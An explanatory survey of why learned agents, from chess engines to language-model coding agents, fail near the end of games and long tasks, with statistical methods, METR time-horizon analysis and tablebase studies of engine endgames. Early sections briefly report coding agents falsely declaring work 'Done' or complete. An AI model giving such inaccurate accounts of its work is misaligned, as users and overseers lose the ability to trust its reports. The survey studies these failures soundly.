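# Why learned agents fail to finish: testing competence in the last phase of games and long tasks

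## What it means for an agent to fail at finishing

A learned agent is a computer program that acts in a sequence of steps and whose behaviour comes from training rather than hand-written rules. Examples include chess and Go engines built on neural networks, programs that learn to play video games, and language models that edit code or operate a computer for someone. Some of these agents do well for most of a game or task and then go wrong near the end. Anyone who wants to fix such an agent first has to find out whether its weakness is really in the last phase.

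Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024), in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, trained a neural network to choose chess moves without looking ahead. In overwhelmingly won positions, it sometimes switched between winning plans instead of carrying one through. In one game it could have forced checkmate in three moves, but it chose a move that led to mate in five. Its position was still winning after that move, but the network could switch plans again on the next turn, and every extra turn is another chance to blunder into a draw or a loss.

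*On Catastrophic Interference in Atari 2600 Games* (Fedus, Ghosh and colleagues, 2020) describes a second agent, which learned the early part of the video game Montezuma's Revenge and then stayed stuck in one room no matter how much longer it trained. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) describes a third agent, which wrote software. It merged a set of changes, passed 225 tests, sent the result to the wrong repository and reported "Done."

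All three did well up to some point and then fell short, the game player much earlier in its task than the other two. Their failures may have different causes.

### Agents, policies and phases

An *agent* observes its situation, acts, observes the result, and acts again. A chess engine observes the position on the board and acts by making a move. Agents built on language models follow the same loop, but they also plan before they act, draw on a memory of the work so far, and update that memory after each step (Wang, Bai and colleagues, 2026, *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?*).

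An agent's *policy* is the rule that maps what it observes to its next action, and here that rule is usually a neural network. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) introduced AlphaZero, a program for chess, shogi and Go whose network takes in a position and gives every move a probability.

The same network produces a *value estimate* $v$, which approximates the average result $z$ to expect from position $s$, or $v \approx \mathbb{E}[z \mid s]$. AlphaZero counts a loss as −1, a draw as 0 and a win as +1, whether the win takes twenty moves or a hundred, so the value estimate doesn't distinguish fast wins from slow ones. Leela Chess Zero, an open-source engine that follows AlphaZero's design, has the same limitation. Its developers added an output that predicts the remaining length of the game, hoping to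 reduce "shuffling" on the way to a win (Lc0, 2020).

The network that Ruoss and colleagues trained predicts a win percentage for each legal move and plays the move with the highest one. This causes trouble in won positions because the network sorts percentages into 128 equal bins, so the top bin holds everything above about 99.2%. In the training data, every forced mate counts as 100%, however many moves it takes. When several moves land in the top bin, the choice among them is close to arbitrary.

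*Search* means looking ahead through possible continuations before choosing a move. AlphaZero simulates many continuations, favouring moves that have a high probability under the policy, have led to good values so far, and have rarely been tried in earlier simulations. As Lc0's *Alphazero Primer* explains, the engine then plays the move it tried in the most simulations. Search can make up for a poor first choice by the network, so to assess a claim that an engine is weak in endgames, readers need to know whether the network played alone or with search.

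In *training by self-play*, the program plays games against itself, with search choosing the moves for both sides. Training then adjusts the network's value estimates towards the actual results and its move probabilities towards the moves that search preferred. The network therefore learns only from positions that its own games reach. Ruoss and colleagues instead used ten million human games, with positions and moves scored by the engine Stockfish. Human players often resign lost games, so such a collection may contain relatively few wins carried through to mate.

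A *run* is one attempt at a task, from first step to last. Researchers also call this a "trajectory" or "episode". A *phase* is a stretch of a task in which the situations are similar and require similar skills. The standard example is the chess endgame, when few pieces remain, the king becomes an attacking piece, and pushing a pawn to the far side of the board often decides the game.

Chess players roughly agree on where the endgame begins, but most tasks have no such convention, so researchers use proxies. Fedus and colleagues split a video game wherever the score changes, since a new score often marks a milestone such as picking up a key. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (Rahman, Kim and colleagues, 2026) divides the runs of language model agents into early, middle and late thirds by step count. Thirds are easy to compute, but they can mix phases. One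 coding agent may spend the entire last third of its run testing while another is still editing, so an average over both doesn't measure either skill separately.

### Weak at the end, or only weak-looking

The question is whether an agent has *phase-dependent competence*, meaning a difference in skill between phases that remains after accounting for difficulty and earlier errors.

Difficulty matters because late situations may be harder than early ones. If most middlegame positions offer five acceptable moves and most endgame positions only one, an agent equally skilled at both will make more mistakes in the endgame. A fair comparison needs early and late situations of similar difficulty, or an outside measure of what a good agent could have achieved in each.

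Earlier errors matter because they often become visible long after the agent makes them. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (2026) includes a session in which a coding agent confirmed that all ten tasks were complete, and the user immediately hit an error because the database lacked a column that the new feature needed. An earlier step should have created that column, so much of the blame belongs to that step, though the final check should also have caught the omission. In the case from Yang and colleagues, the merge and the tests were sound, but the delivery went wrong. That looks much more like a weakness in the last phase, though one run can't establish it.

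To measure an agent's skill late in a task, each step must be scored separately from earlier errors. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) had language models keep a running total. Each turn named a word, and the model had to look up the word's number and add it. If a model makes a mistake at turn 10 and adds perfectly afterward, its total is wrong at every later turn. Scoring each turn's addition based on the total the model started from would count only the mistake at turn 10.

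Most tasks are less clear-cut than addition, so the scorer needs a definition of a mistake. Rahman and colleagues count a mistake only when the agent commits to a decision rather than merely reading something, the decision is wrong given what the agent knew at the time, and it leads away from every route that could still solve the task. They also separate new mistakes from those that follow from an earlier one, a distinction that a test of the last phase depends on.

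An agent can seem bad at finishing just because the task is long. The *first-mistake rate* is the chance that an agent makes its first mistake at a given step, if it has made none before. An agent with a rate of 1% at every step gets through a hundred steps without a mistake about 37% of the time, because $0.99^{100} \approx 0.37$. Most of its runs of that length contain a mistake, even though its first-mistake rate is no higher at step 100 than at step 1.

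An agent can also fail to finish without making a mistake, as chess shows. A *tablebase* is a computed table giving the result under perfect play for every chess position with few enough pieces. It can be used to check for *outcome-changing mistakes*, which are moves that turn a win into a draw or loss, or a draw into a loss. A check for only these mistakes would not flag an agent that chose mate in five when mate in three was available, or one that made fifty aimless moves that each kept the win. A test of finishing therefore has to measure whether the agent makes progress toward the win as well as whether it keeps the win.

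Opponents can also hide an agent's inability to finish by resigning, because the agent then never has to play out the win. Ruoss and colleagues noticed that their network earned a lower rating against other programs than against people, and one reason they suggest is that people tend to resign hopeless positions while programs play on.

### Six explanations and how to separate them

When an agent does fail near the end, there are six main candidates for the cause.

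- *Errors that add up*: the agent is equally reliable throughout, and a long run gives it more chances to go wrong.
- *An objective that does not reward finishing*: the scoring used in training pays as much for a slow win as for a quick one, or as much for announcing that the work is complete as for completing it.
- *Too little training on late states*: most training runs end or go astray before the last phase, so the network has had little practice there.
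- *Learning in one phase that damages another*: one set of network weights serves the whole task, and adjusting them for late situations spoils what the network had learned for early ones, or the reverse (researchers call this interference).
- *A misleading history*: a language model agent works from a record of its own run, and because its training taught it to continue text in the likeliest way, errors in that record can prompt more errors, an effect Sinha and colleagues call self-conditioning.
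- *A situation that changed*: something in the task or its surroundings altered during the run and the agent carries on as before, as in an example from Wang and colleagues where an agent keeps writing queries for a database whose columns have new names.

Each of these predicts a different result from some experiment.

| Explanation | Test | Result that points to it |
|---|---|---|
| Errors that add up | Estimate the first-mistake rate at each step, comparing steps of similar difficulty | The rate stays level to the end |
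| An objective that does not reward finishing | Check for progress as well as mistakes, then change the scoring so that finishing pays | The agent holds its advantage without using it, and finishes once the scoring changes |
| Too little training on late states | Give the same network more training from late states | It learns to finish and keeps its earlier skill |
| Learning in one phase that damages another | Train a separate copy from late states only | The copy learns to finish; the original does not, even with late states in its training data |
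| A misleading history | Keep the current state and replace the record of earlier steps with an error-free one of equal length | Mistakes become rarer |
| A situation that changed | Make the same change early in some runs and late in others, and leave the rest alone | The agent finishes the undisturbed runs and fails after the change |

The last row describes a *late-change test*, which also includes early changes for comparison. If the early changes do as much harm as the late ones, the agent is bad at noticing change in general, not just in the last phase.

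A sensible first test is a *late-start test*, which places the agent directly in a late state, without further training, and measures how well it finishes from there. The agent then starts the last phase with no earlier errors of its own and no record of them in its input. If it finishes well, the likelier causes of its failures in full runs are accumulated errors, a misleading history or a change during the run. If it finishes badly, the likelier causes are the objective, too little training on late states, and interference. The test's main weakness is that experimenters tend to pick tidy states, and an agent may finish well from those but still fail from the messier ones that its own play produces.

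An agent's design can sometimes rule out a cause of failure before any test. The network that Ruoss and colleagues built receives the current board and almost nothing of what came before, so a misleading history can't be what makes it drift. If anything, it has too little history, since its input doesn't show which plan it was following a move ago.

A failure to finish can also have more than one cause, as is probably true in the chess case. An objective that doesn't reward speed makes won games longer, and when each move carries a small, steady chance of error, a longer game is more likely to include one. Rewarding quick wins or lowering the error rate would help. If changing the scoring makes the draws disappear, the experimenter has found one repair that works but has not shown that the errors were harmless.

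The diagnosis matters most when someone proposes a *specialist*, a network trained for one phase and used only there. A specialist directly remedies interference, because training one network cannot overwrite the weights of another. It would do little for an agent whose scoring never rewarded finishing, because a specialist trained on the same scoring could go just as long without finishing.

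## Telling a weak last phase from errors that add up

A falling success curve is poor evidence of a weak last phase, because the share of runs still free of mistakes can only fall or stay level. The first-mistake rate is more informative because it counts only runs with no earlier mistakes.

At step $t$ the rate is

$$h_t = P(\text{first mistake at step } t \mid \text{no mistake before step } t),$$

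and the share of runs still clean after $n$ steps is the product $S_n = (1-h_1)(1-h_2)\cdots(1-h_n)$. Counting stops at the first mistake because later ones may follow from it.

Suppose two agents each work through 30 steps. The first has a 3% error rate at every step, while the second has a 3% error rate for the first 20 steps and 6% for the last 10.

| Share of all runs | First mistake in steps 1–10 | In steps 11–20 | In steps 21–30 | Still clean |
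|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3% throughout | 26% | 19% | 14% | 40% |
| 3%, then 6% in the last ten steps | 26% | 19% | 25% | 29% |

The steady agent spoils 60% of its runs without having a weak phase, and it looks better at the end than at the start if we count only how many runs it spoils in each phase. The second agent is twice as error-prone in the last ten steps, yet it spoils no more runs there than in the first ten. The difference appears only when we divide each count by the number of runs that were still free of mistakes when the phase began. For both agents, 54 of every 100 runs reach step 21 without a mistake. The steady agent then spoils 14 of those 54, or 26%, and the second agent spoils 25, or 46%.

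You can't detect the second agent's weakness from final scores alone, because an agent with a steady error rate of 4% would also finish 29% of its runs without an error.

### Success on longer and longer tasks

The best-known falling curve for language model agents comes from METR, a non-profit in Berkeley that evaluates AI systems. METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and gives each task to an AI agent six times. It then fits a curve relating the agent's chance of success $p$ to the human time $t$:

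$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = \alpha - \beta \log_2 t.$$

An agent's *50% time horizon* is the human completion time at which this curve crosses 50%. METR introduced the measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), which found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Horizons at 80% reliability were roughly a fifth as long.

METR's latest update is *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and that this time horizon doubles about every 3.6 months. The agents remain weaker where success depends on judgment. When METR asked models to design new evaluations, its staff considered none of the evaluations useful (Newsroom America, *METR's Updated Time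 Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks*, 2026).

Such curves don't by themselves show that agents deteriorate as they work, because a steady 3% failure rate also produces a non-linear curve. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (Albayaydh, Zhao and Flechais, 2026) reviews 27 papers on agent failures and concludes that "failure compounds non-linearly with task length". Part of its evidence is METR's 2025 result that agents completed nearly all tasks that take people under four minutes and fewer than 10% of those that take over four hours. Another study it cites is better evidence of deterioration, because it at least holds the task fixed. Web agents that succeeded on 40–50% of short tasks fell below 10% when the same task came inside a longer history.

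The philosopher Toby Ord proposed that steady errors could explain METR's whole curve. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, assumed that an agent has the same chance of failing in each minute that a person would need for the task. Success then decays like a radioactive element,

$$S(t) = 2^{-t/T},$$

where the half-life $T$ is the 50% horizon. An agent with a one-hour half-life would finish half of all one-hour tasks, a quarter of two-hour tasks and an eighth of three-hour tasks. The idea suits tasks that consist of many steps, any one of which can sink the attempt. It fitted METR's data reasonably well with a single number per agent, and it would make long tasks hard without any weakness at the end.

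METR's 2025 paper already gave a reason to doubt that agents fail at a constant rate. If they did, the 80% horizon should be about a third of the 50% horizon, but METR measured about a fifth. Agents failed on short tasks more often than the half-life predicted.

Ord withdrew the claim that the failure rate is constant in February 2026, after another analyst refitted the data with a *Weibull distribution*. This adds a second number, $k$, which allows the failure rate to change with time. The rate falls if $k$ is below 1, stays level at 1 and rises above 1. *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* reports that $k$ was significantly below 1 for every model, and mostly near 0.6. For people, it was about 0.37. $k$ hardly changed as models improved, but newer models had a lower failure rate at every task length.

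These values of $k$ lead to quite different predictions away from the 50% horizon:

| Task length | Constant rate ($k=1$) | AI agents ($k \approx 0.6$) | People ($k \approx 0.37$) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A tenth of the 50% horizon | 93% | 84% | 74% |
| Equal to the horizon | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Twice the horizon | 25% | 35% | 41% |
| Four times the horizon | 6% | 20% | 31% |

The refit is evidence against a rising failure rate, but it doesn't settle the shape of the curve. METR's formula fits slightly better than the Weibull. The two curves nearly agree in the middle but differ greatly at the extremes, where the Weibull's 99% horizon is a twentieth as long as the one from METR's formula. Ord considers horizons at that level of reliability very uncertain.

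The first-mistake rate can also fall without agents getting steadier as they work. Suppose an agent has a constant mistake rate of 1% per step on half its tasks and 5% on the other half. If an evaluator pools all its 30-step runs, the first-mistake rate is 2.8% in the first third, 2.4% in the second and 2.1% in the last. The rate falls because most runs on the hard tasks go wrong early, so the runs still free of mistakes near the end are mostly on easy ones.

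METR's results look like such a mixture. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that on tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, a GPT-5 agent with a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes always succeeded on around a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. If every run had been a coin toss, six runs would all succeed on only about one task in 64. Much of the agent's failure at this length therefore comes from tasks it can't do, rather than from random errors that are equally likely at every minute.

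The time a task takes a human is also an uneven measure of its difficulty. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-analysed the results of 26 AI systems on 228 METR tasks and estimated from the data how difficulty grows with human time. Difficulty barely rose between 2 and 30 minutes, then climbed steadily. Going from 3 to 30 minutes is much easier for an AI system than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. An analyst who treats minutes as equal units could mistake the flat stretch for an agent becoming more reliable.

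The main limitation of METR's curve for testing a last phase is that it doesn't show when in a run a failure began. METR records one result per run, and the curve compares whole tasks of different lengths. On a four-hour task, a failure that began in the first few minutes counts the same as one that began at the very end.

### Chess games between language models

Chess should make it easier to tell a weak last phase from errors that add up, because an engine can assess the position after every move. *Game Arena* (Doerschuk-Tiberi, Yan and colleagues, 2026) describes a platform run by Kaggle, a site for data-science competitions, on which language models play each other. Eleven models current in February 2026 played chess. Each pair played 40 games, with each model playing White in 20. On every turn, a model received the position and all the moves so far, but no list of legal moves. If it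 proposed an illegal or badly formatted move, the platform reported only that the move was invalid. After four failed attempts on one turn, the model lost the game.

Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues used Stockfish to estimate each side's chance of winning throughout every game, rescaled the games to a common length and averaged the results. The models were roughly level in the opening. In the middlegame, the chances of Google's Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash rose towards near certainty, while those of the weakest models fell steadily. The researchers attribute the main differences to better decisions in the middlegame and endgame.

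The curves support the first half of that explanation better than the second. A win probability depends on everything that happened earlier in the game. A player who starts level at 50% and gives away one percentage point more than the opponent on every move has a 40% chance of winning after ten moves and 20% after thirty, even though the quality of the moves stays the same. So a low curve in the endgame may only reflect mistakes from the middlegame. The slope is more informative than the height, and the change from a flat opening to a steep middlegame does suggest that the weaker models' moves got worse relative to their opponents'.

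Rescaling the games to a common length also groups different phases together. Ninety percent of the way through a game that ends on move 25, most pieces may still be on the board, whereas the same point in an 80-move game is probably an endgame. Because every decisive game ends with one winner, the average curves of strong and weak models must also be far apart by the end, whichever phase decided the games.

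To separate inherited positions from bad moves, an analyst would score each move by what it gives away:

$$\text{loss} = W(\text{best move}) - W(\text{move played}),$$

where $W$ is the engine's win probability after the move. Earlier errors drop out, because both terms start from the position the player actually faced. The analyst would then sort moves by the pieces left on the board and compare early and late positions with similar win probabilities and similar numbers of good moves. Matching the win probabilities matters because a player in a hopeless position has almost nothing left to lose. Without it, a model that reached most of its endgames already beaten would seem to play them almost perfectly. With few enough pieces left, a tablebase can replace the engine's estimate. Kaggle has released the complete games, so anyone can make this calculation.

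The illegal moves are better evidence of late weakness, since even a lost position usually has legal moves. The Gemini models needed fewer than 0.2 retries per game, while DeepSeek V3.2 and Claude Haiku 4.5 consistently needed more than five and often more than ten. In games with many retries, only about 10–20% of the retries came in the first half. Since both halves have the same number of turns, the retry rate per turn was roughly four to nine times as high in the second half.

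Worse skill may not explain all of this large increase, for at least three reasons. First, Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues suspect that memorised openings make the early moves easy. They found a similar pattern in games started from 20 popular openings, but each opening was only one move per side, and positions that common are still easy to memorise. Second, a frequent error was leaving the king in check, and a player under attack faces more checks, so bad positions can lead to illegal moves. Third, the rules end the game when a model makes four failed attempts on one turn, so a game lost this way always ends with a cluster of retries.

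A cleaner count would use only the first attempt on each turn and compare the share of illegal attempts early and late in the game. It would do this separately for turns in and out of check, and for positions with similar numbers of legal moves. If the share still rose, that would suggest a decline in the ability to track the board.

### The runs that reach the end

Even when every move is scored correctly, the measured error rate late in a task depends on which runs supply the late moves. In the example with easy and hard tasks, suppose the agent's error rate doubles in the last ten steps, from 1% to 2% on easy tasks and from 5% to 10% on hard ones. The pooled rate rises only from 2.8% in the first third to 3.9% in the last. If the error rate on each kind of task rose by only 40%, the pooled rate would be 2.8% in both thirds, and comparing them would not reveal the weakness.

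In chess, too, a weak model may lose to strong opponents before the endgame, so most of its endgames would be against other weak models. Its average endgame opponent would then be weaker than its average opening opponent.

Selection affects human results too, because METR usually takes a task's human time only from successful attempts. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) took failed human attempts into account. The AI horizons rose by 28–47%, but the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variant of the analysis.

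Differences in difficulty can make an agent look weaker in the last phase when its skill hasn't changed. Suppose an agent errs on 2% of easy steps and 8% of hard ones in every phase. If a fifth of the early steps and three fifths of the late steps are hard, its average error rate rises from 3.2% to 5.6%. Selection and difficulty often have opposite effects on the error rate, so a rate that stays the same across phases may come from two large effects that cancel. A single average for each phase can't distinguish that case from an agent that is equally good throughout.

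### Estimating the rate by phase

The following procedure deals with most of these problems. It needs a record of every run and a rule for what counts as a mistake.

1. Define the phases by the situation, before looking at the results. The number of pieces left on the board would do, or a milestone such as the first time the code passes its tests. Thirds of each run's actual length are a poor choice when a mistake can end the run, because such a mistake always lands in the last third.

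2. Find the first mistake in each run, which requires labels for individual steps, and ignore everything after it. If a run stops for another reason, such as an exhausted token budget, count its steps up to that point and record no mistake. This is fair only if the stop had nothing to do with approaching trouble. Resignations and runs in which the agent gave up don't meet that condition, so report them separately.

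3. For each phase $p$, divide the number of first mistakes $d_p$ by the number of steps $n_p$ that the agent began with a clean record: $\hat{h}_p = d_p/n_p$. For the agent whose rate doubles in the last ten steps, 100 runs would give about 45 first mistakes in 1,520 clean steps early on, and 25 in 418 at the end. The rates are 3% and 6%, as they should be.

4. Adjust for difficulty and for the mixture of tasks. One suitable model is

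$$\log\frac{h}{1-h} = a + b \cdot \text{late} + c \cdot \text{difficulty} + u_{\text{task}},$$

where "late" is 1 in the last phase and 0 before it, and $u_{\text{task}}$ gives each task its own underlying rate. A positive $b$ means the agent errs more often late than on comparable early steps. The difficulty scores should come from an engine, from people or from other agents. If they come from the tested agent's own failures, every step it is bad at will count as difficult, and the adjustment will remove the weakness under investigation.

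5. Calculate the uncertainty. For independent runs, the standard error of the logarithm of the ratio between two rates is roughly $\sqrt{1/d_1 + 1/d_2}$, where $d_1$ and $d_2$ are the numbers of first mistakes in the two phases. The 100 runs above give a ratio of 2.0, with a 95% interval from about 1.2 to 3.3. With 25 runs the interval would stretch from 0.8 to 5.4, which is too wide to show any difference.

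6. Widen the interval if the runs aren't independent. Nguyen and Fithian allow for correlation between repeated runs of one task and between related tasks, and METR's 228 tasks form only 79 families. The usual remedy is a *bootstrap*: draw whole tasks or families at random, with replacement, repeat the full calculation on each draw, and see how much the answer varies. Drawing individual steps would make the result look far too precise. For its poker results, Game Arena draws whole 100-hand sessions for the same reason.

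7. Repeat the analysis with other reasonable phase boundaries and definitions of a mistake. Small choices can matter. METR (2026) corrected one error in its curve fitting and saw the 50% horizons of recent models fall by up to 20%, with less effect on older ones. If moving the boundary by a few steps changes the sign of $b$, the data don't support a conclusion either way.

Evaluators usually have the least data on the last phase, where they need the most. METR estimated a time horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gives the shortage of very long tasks as one reason the interval is so wide. Running more complete attempts is a slow way to get more data. At a 5% error rate per step, only about 36 of every 100 runs reach step 21 without an error, and those 36 may not be typical. A late-start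 test can include as many late states as the evaluator wants, and the evaluator chooses them, so the agent's earlier failures don't determine which ones it faces.

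## Checking endgame moves against perfect play in chess and Go

Computers have solved every chess ending with seven or fewer pieces, counting the kings. In those endings an evaluator can look up whether a move kept the win, kept the draw or worsened the result. In *Assessing Human Error Against a Benchmark of Perfection*, Anderson, Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2016) preferred such lookups to an engine's ratings for studying human mistakes, because an engine may rate one move above another when both lead to the same result, and there is no clear rule for deciding from its ratings which moves are errors.

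### How a tablebase works

A tablebase covers one set of pieces at a time, such as king and queen against king and rook. The program that builds it lists every legal arrangement of those pieces, with each side to move, and works backwards from checkmate.

1. Mark every checkmate as lost for the player to move, at distance 0.
2. Mark a position as won if at least one move leads to a position that is lost for the opponent. Its distance is one more than that of the quickest such loss.
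3. Mark a position as lost if every legal move leads to a position that is won for the opponent. Its distance is one more than that of the slowest such win, because the loser holds out as long as possible.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until they mark nothing new. All remaining positions are draws.

A capture or promotion leads to a position in a different table, which builders need to have first. A capture in an eight-piece ending leads to a seven-piece table, and a promotion leads to an eight-piece table with one pawn fewer. Builders therefore begin with pawnless endings.

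Besides the result, a table stores a distance. Three kinds are common:

- *Depth to mate* counts the moves to checkmate, if the winner takes the shortest route and the loser the longest.
- *Depth to conversion* counts the moves to checkmate or to a capture or promotion that keeps the win.
- *Depth to zeroing* counts the moves to checkmate or to a capture or pawn move that keeps the win. Captures and pawn moves reset the count for the fifty-move rule, under which a player can claim a draw after fifty moves by each side without either.

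Only the last of these, which accounts for the fifty-move rule, reliably lets a player avoid such a draw. Following it can also lead to strange-looking pawn moves, and engines with access to only part of this information have other oddities.

Bojun Guo, a volunteer, built the seven-piece Syzygy tablebases in five months, mostly on two machines, according to *7 piece syzygy tablebases are complete* from Lichess, a free chess site run by a charity. They cover about 420 trillion positions, and there are about 90 times as many positions with eight pieces.

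In February 2026 Lichess put part of the eight-piece set online. Lichess' *Op1* explains that this part covers positions in which a white pawn and a black pawn face each other on the same file, so neither can promote before a capture. Because the pair stays on the board until then, the builders did not need the eight-piece tables without pawns. The files take up 63 tebibytes and hold 1.3% of legal eight-piece positions, but they cover about half of the eight-piece endings that players reach.

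The complete eight-piece set is much further off. In May 2026, Ronald de Man, posting as syzygy, announced a program that can build the tables on ordinary hardware with enough disk space (*disk-based 8-piece TB generator*). He has built two of the 2,520 tables, one of them for four knights against two rooks. He estimates that the full set would fill 1.5 to 2 petabytes and doesn't expect anyone to finish it before the end of 2030.

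### Mistakes and how far ahead they lie

A tablebase identifies every mistake that gives up a win or a draw. Lost positions are excluded from the count because no move can make the result worse.

A tablebase also measures difficulty independently of the agent under test. If a position has $n$ legal moves and $b$ of them are mistakes, a player who moves at random errs with probability $b/n$. Anderson and colleagues studied human play in positions with six or fewer pieces, 24.6 million from fast online games and 880,000 from top tournaments. People erred more often as $b$ rose. Measures of difficulty predicted their mistakes better than the player's rating or the time left on the clock did.

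*On the Road to Perfection?* (Haque, Wei and Müller, 2022) sorted positions by *decision depth* instead. In a won position, this is the depth to mate. In a drawn position, it is the longest depth to mate after any losing move. Haque's 2021 master's thesis of the same title, on the same experiments, gives an example in which Black can draw but has three moves that lose in 15, 15 and 17 half-moves (a half-move is one move by one player). The decision depth is therefore 17. A player relying on calculation alone would have to look that far ahead to see that all three moves lose.

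Decision depth is only a rough guide to difficulty, because a long win can begin with an obvious move. The longest win with king, queen and rook against king and queen takes 131 half-moves, yet Haque found that the network of Leela Chess Zero (Lc0) ranked a winning first move highest without any search.

### Lc0 in three- and four-piece endings

Haque and colleagues tested Lc0 version 0.27 in 2021. They took three endings with three pieces on the board and six with two pieces on each side, and generated every legal position, counting mirror images once. They kept the positions in which the player to move could win or draw and at least one legal move would spoil that result. Lc0 then chose one move in each of these positions.

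The strong network had a self-play rating of 3062 Elo, a scale on which a 100-point lead means an expected score of about 64%. The weak network, rated 1717, was taken from early in training, 60 updates after random play. Each network played both on its own and with 400 search steps, each of which adds about one position to the tree of continuations.

| Ending | Positions | Weak network | Weak, 400 steps | Strong network | Strong, 400 steps |
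|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| King and pawn v king | 8,596 | 390 | 13 | 5 | 0 |
| Queen v queen | 2,055,004 | 175,623 | 12,740 | 3,075 | 36 |
| Queen v rook | 1,579,833 | 141,104 | 3,750 | 4,011 | 46 |
| Rook v rook | 2,429,734 | 177,263 | 6,097 | 252 | 0 |
| Pawn v pawn | 4,733,080 | 474,896 | 41,763 | 20,884 | 423 |
| Pawn v queen | 4,320,585 | 449,807 | 46,981 | 6,132 | 13 |
| Pawn v rook | 5,514,997 | 643,187 | 60,605 | 13,227 | 196 |
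| All four-piece endings | 20,633,233 | 2,061,880 | 171,936 | 47,581 | 714 |

The last four columns show the number of mistakes. The strong network erred in 0.23% of the four-piece positions without search and in 0.003% with 400 steps of search. In queen against rook, mistakes fell from 4,011 to 46. With 1,600 steps, Haque counted one mistake in queen against rook and 89 in total across the four-piece endings.

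Training mattered at least as much as search. Across the four-piece endings, the strong network without search made about a quarter as many mistakes as the weak network with 400 search steps. The networks also differ in size, so training doesn't account for the whole gap.

At these rates, the strong network alone would spoil about 7% of endings that require 30 moves from the winning side, assuming each move carries the average risk. With 400 search steps, it would spoil about 0.1%. If an engine with search repeatedly fails to win simple endings, mistakes of this kind probably aren't the cause.

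These rates weight every legal position equally, including many that would never arise in sensible play. They also aren't adjusted for $b/n$, so we can't tell from the table whether the network is worse at pawn endings than at rook endings or whether pawn endings offer more opportunities for mistakes. Haque's database lists the winning, drawing and losing moves in each position, which is enough to make the adjustment.

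### Rare positions and missing practice

Haque and colleagues found that the strong network, playing without search, had higher error rates at decision depths with few positions, even when those depths were shallow and one might expect fewer errors.

Lack of practice is a natural explanation, since a network has little chance to learn positions that are rare in its training. The error rates for draws and wins also fit this explanation. Draws make up only 3.4% of the queen-against-rook table, and the network erred in 2% of the drawn positions it faced but only 0.15% of the won ones.

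This evidence is indirect because Haque and colleagues counted how many positions of each depth exist, not how many the network saw in its training games. A depth with few positions may also consist mostly of unusual ones with a single correct move. Haque proposed counting positions in Lc0's self-play games, which would test the link to practice more directly. Training the network further on the rare depths would be a stronger test, because mistakes there should become rarer if lack of practice causes them.

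With 400 search steps, errors followed a different pattern. They were unrelated to the number of positions at each decision depth and occurred only at high depths. A later talk by Haque, Husna and colleagues, *Evaluating Strong Engines Against Perfect Endgame Play*, puts the boundary at 35 half-moves. A short search can evidently make up for a lack of practice when the consequences of a move are close enough to find.

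### When search replaces a correct choice

When the search chooses a wrong move, the network on its own usually does too. In a few cases, though, the network ranks a correct move first and the search then chooses a wrong one.

The cause is the way the search divides its effort. At every step it follows the move $a$ with the highest

$$Q(s,a) + U(s,a), \qquad U(s,a) \propto \frac{P(s,a)}{1+N(s,a)}.$$

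Here $Q$ is the average value estimate of the positions examined after the move, $P$ is the probability the network initially gave the move, and $N$ is the number of times the search has tried it. As $N$ grows, $U$ shrinks, so a long search depends mainly on the value estimates. If these are wrong in the positions examined first, the search can abandon a good move that the network initially favored.

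Haque shows this happening in an ending with one pawn on each side. White wins by pushing the pawn two squares and only draws with a king move. The network gave the pawn move a slightly higher probability, 35.6% against 34.8%, but it valued the position after the king move more highly, at 0.15 against 0.11. With 400, 800 and 1,600 search steps, the engine played the king move. In the long winning line, both pawns become queens, and White then wins the new black queen with a series of checks. After about 2,200 steps, the search reached positions that the network valued above 0.99, and from 2,700 steps on, the engine chose the pawn move.

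More search sometimes takes longer to help. In a position with king, queen and rook against king and queen, the engine chose a winning move for the first 36 search steps, then drawing moves until step 80,187, and then a winning move again. A tester would conclude that search hurts in this position after trying only 400, 800 and 1,600 steps, and would miss the problem after trying only 100,000.

For this reason it's worth recording the network's first choice and its choices at several search lengths. If the first choice is wrong and a short search corrects it, the error is in the move probabilities. If the first choice is right but the search replaces it with a wrong move, the error is in the value estimates. Haque and colleagues also ran the search on a single processor thread, because with several threads Lc0 can choose different moves in the same position from run to run.

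### Stockfish and Lc0 compared

*Stockfish or Leela Chess Zero?* (Sadmine, Husna and Müller, 2023) extended the test to Stockfish 15.1 and Lc0 0.29. It covered four three-piece endings, seven four-piece endings, and a 1% sample of positions from six five-piece endings. In the five-piece endings, Black had only a king and a pawn. Without search, Stockfish erred in 1.47% of won positions and 1.67% of drawn ones, while Lc0 erred in 1.32% and 1.07%, respectively. Lc0 did better in most four-piece endings, and Stockfish did better in the three-piece endings and most of the five-piece ones.

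These figures don't show which engine plays endings better. Sadmine and colleagues set both engines to a rating of 2850, the highest that Stockfish's strength setting offered. According to Haque's thesis, Stockfish's lower skill levels choose weaker moves with a certain probability, so some of its errors may come from the setting. Stockfish is also designed to rely more on search, with a small, fast network that evaluates positions at the end of a deep search, and most of the comparison removed that search. When Sadmine and colleagues allowed 400 search steps in three of the four-piece endings, both engines improved greatly and the gap between them narrowed, though Lc0 stayed ahead.

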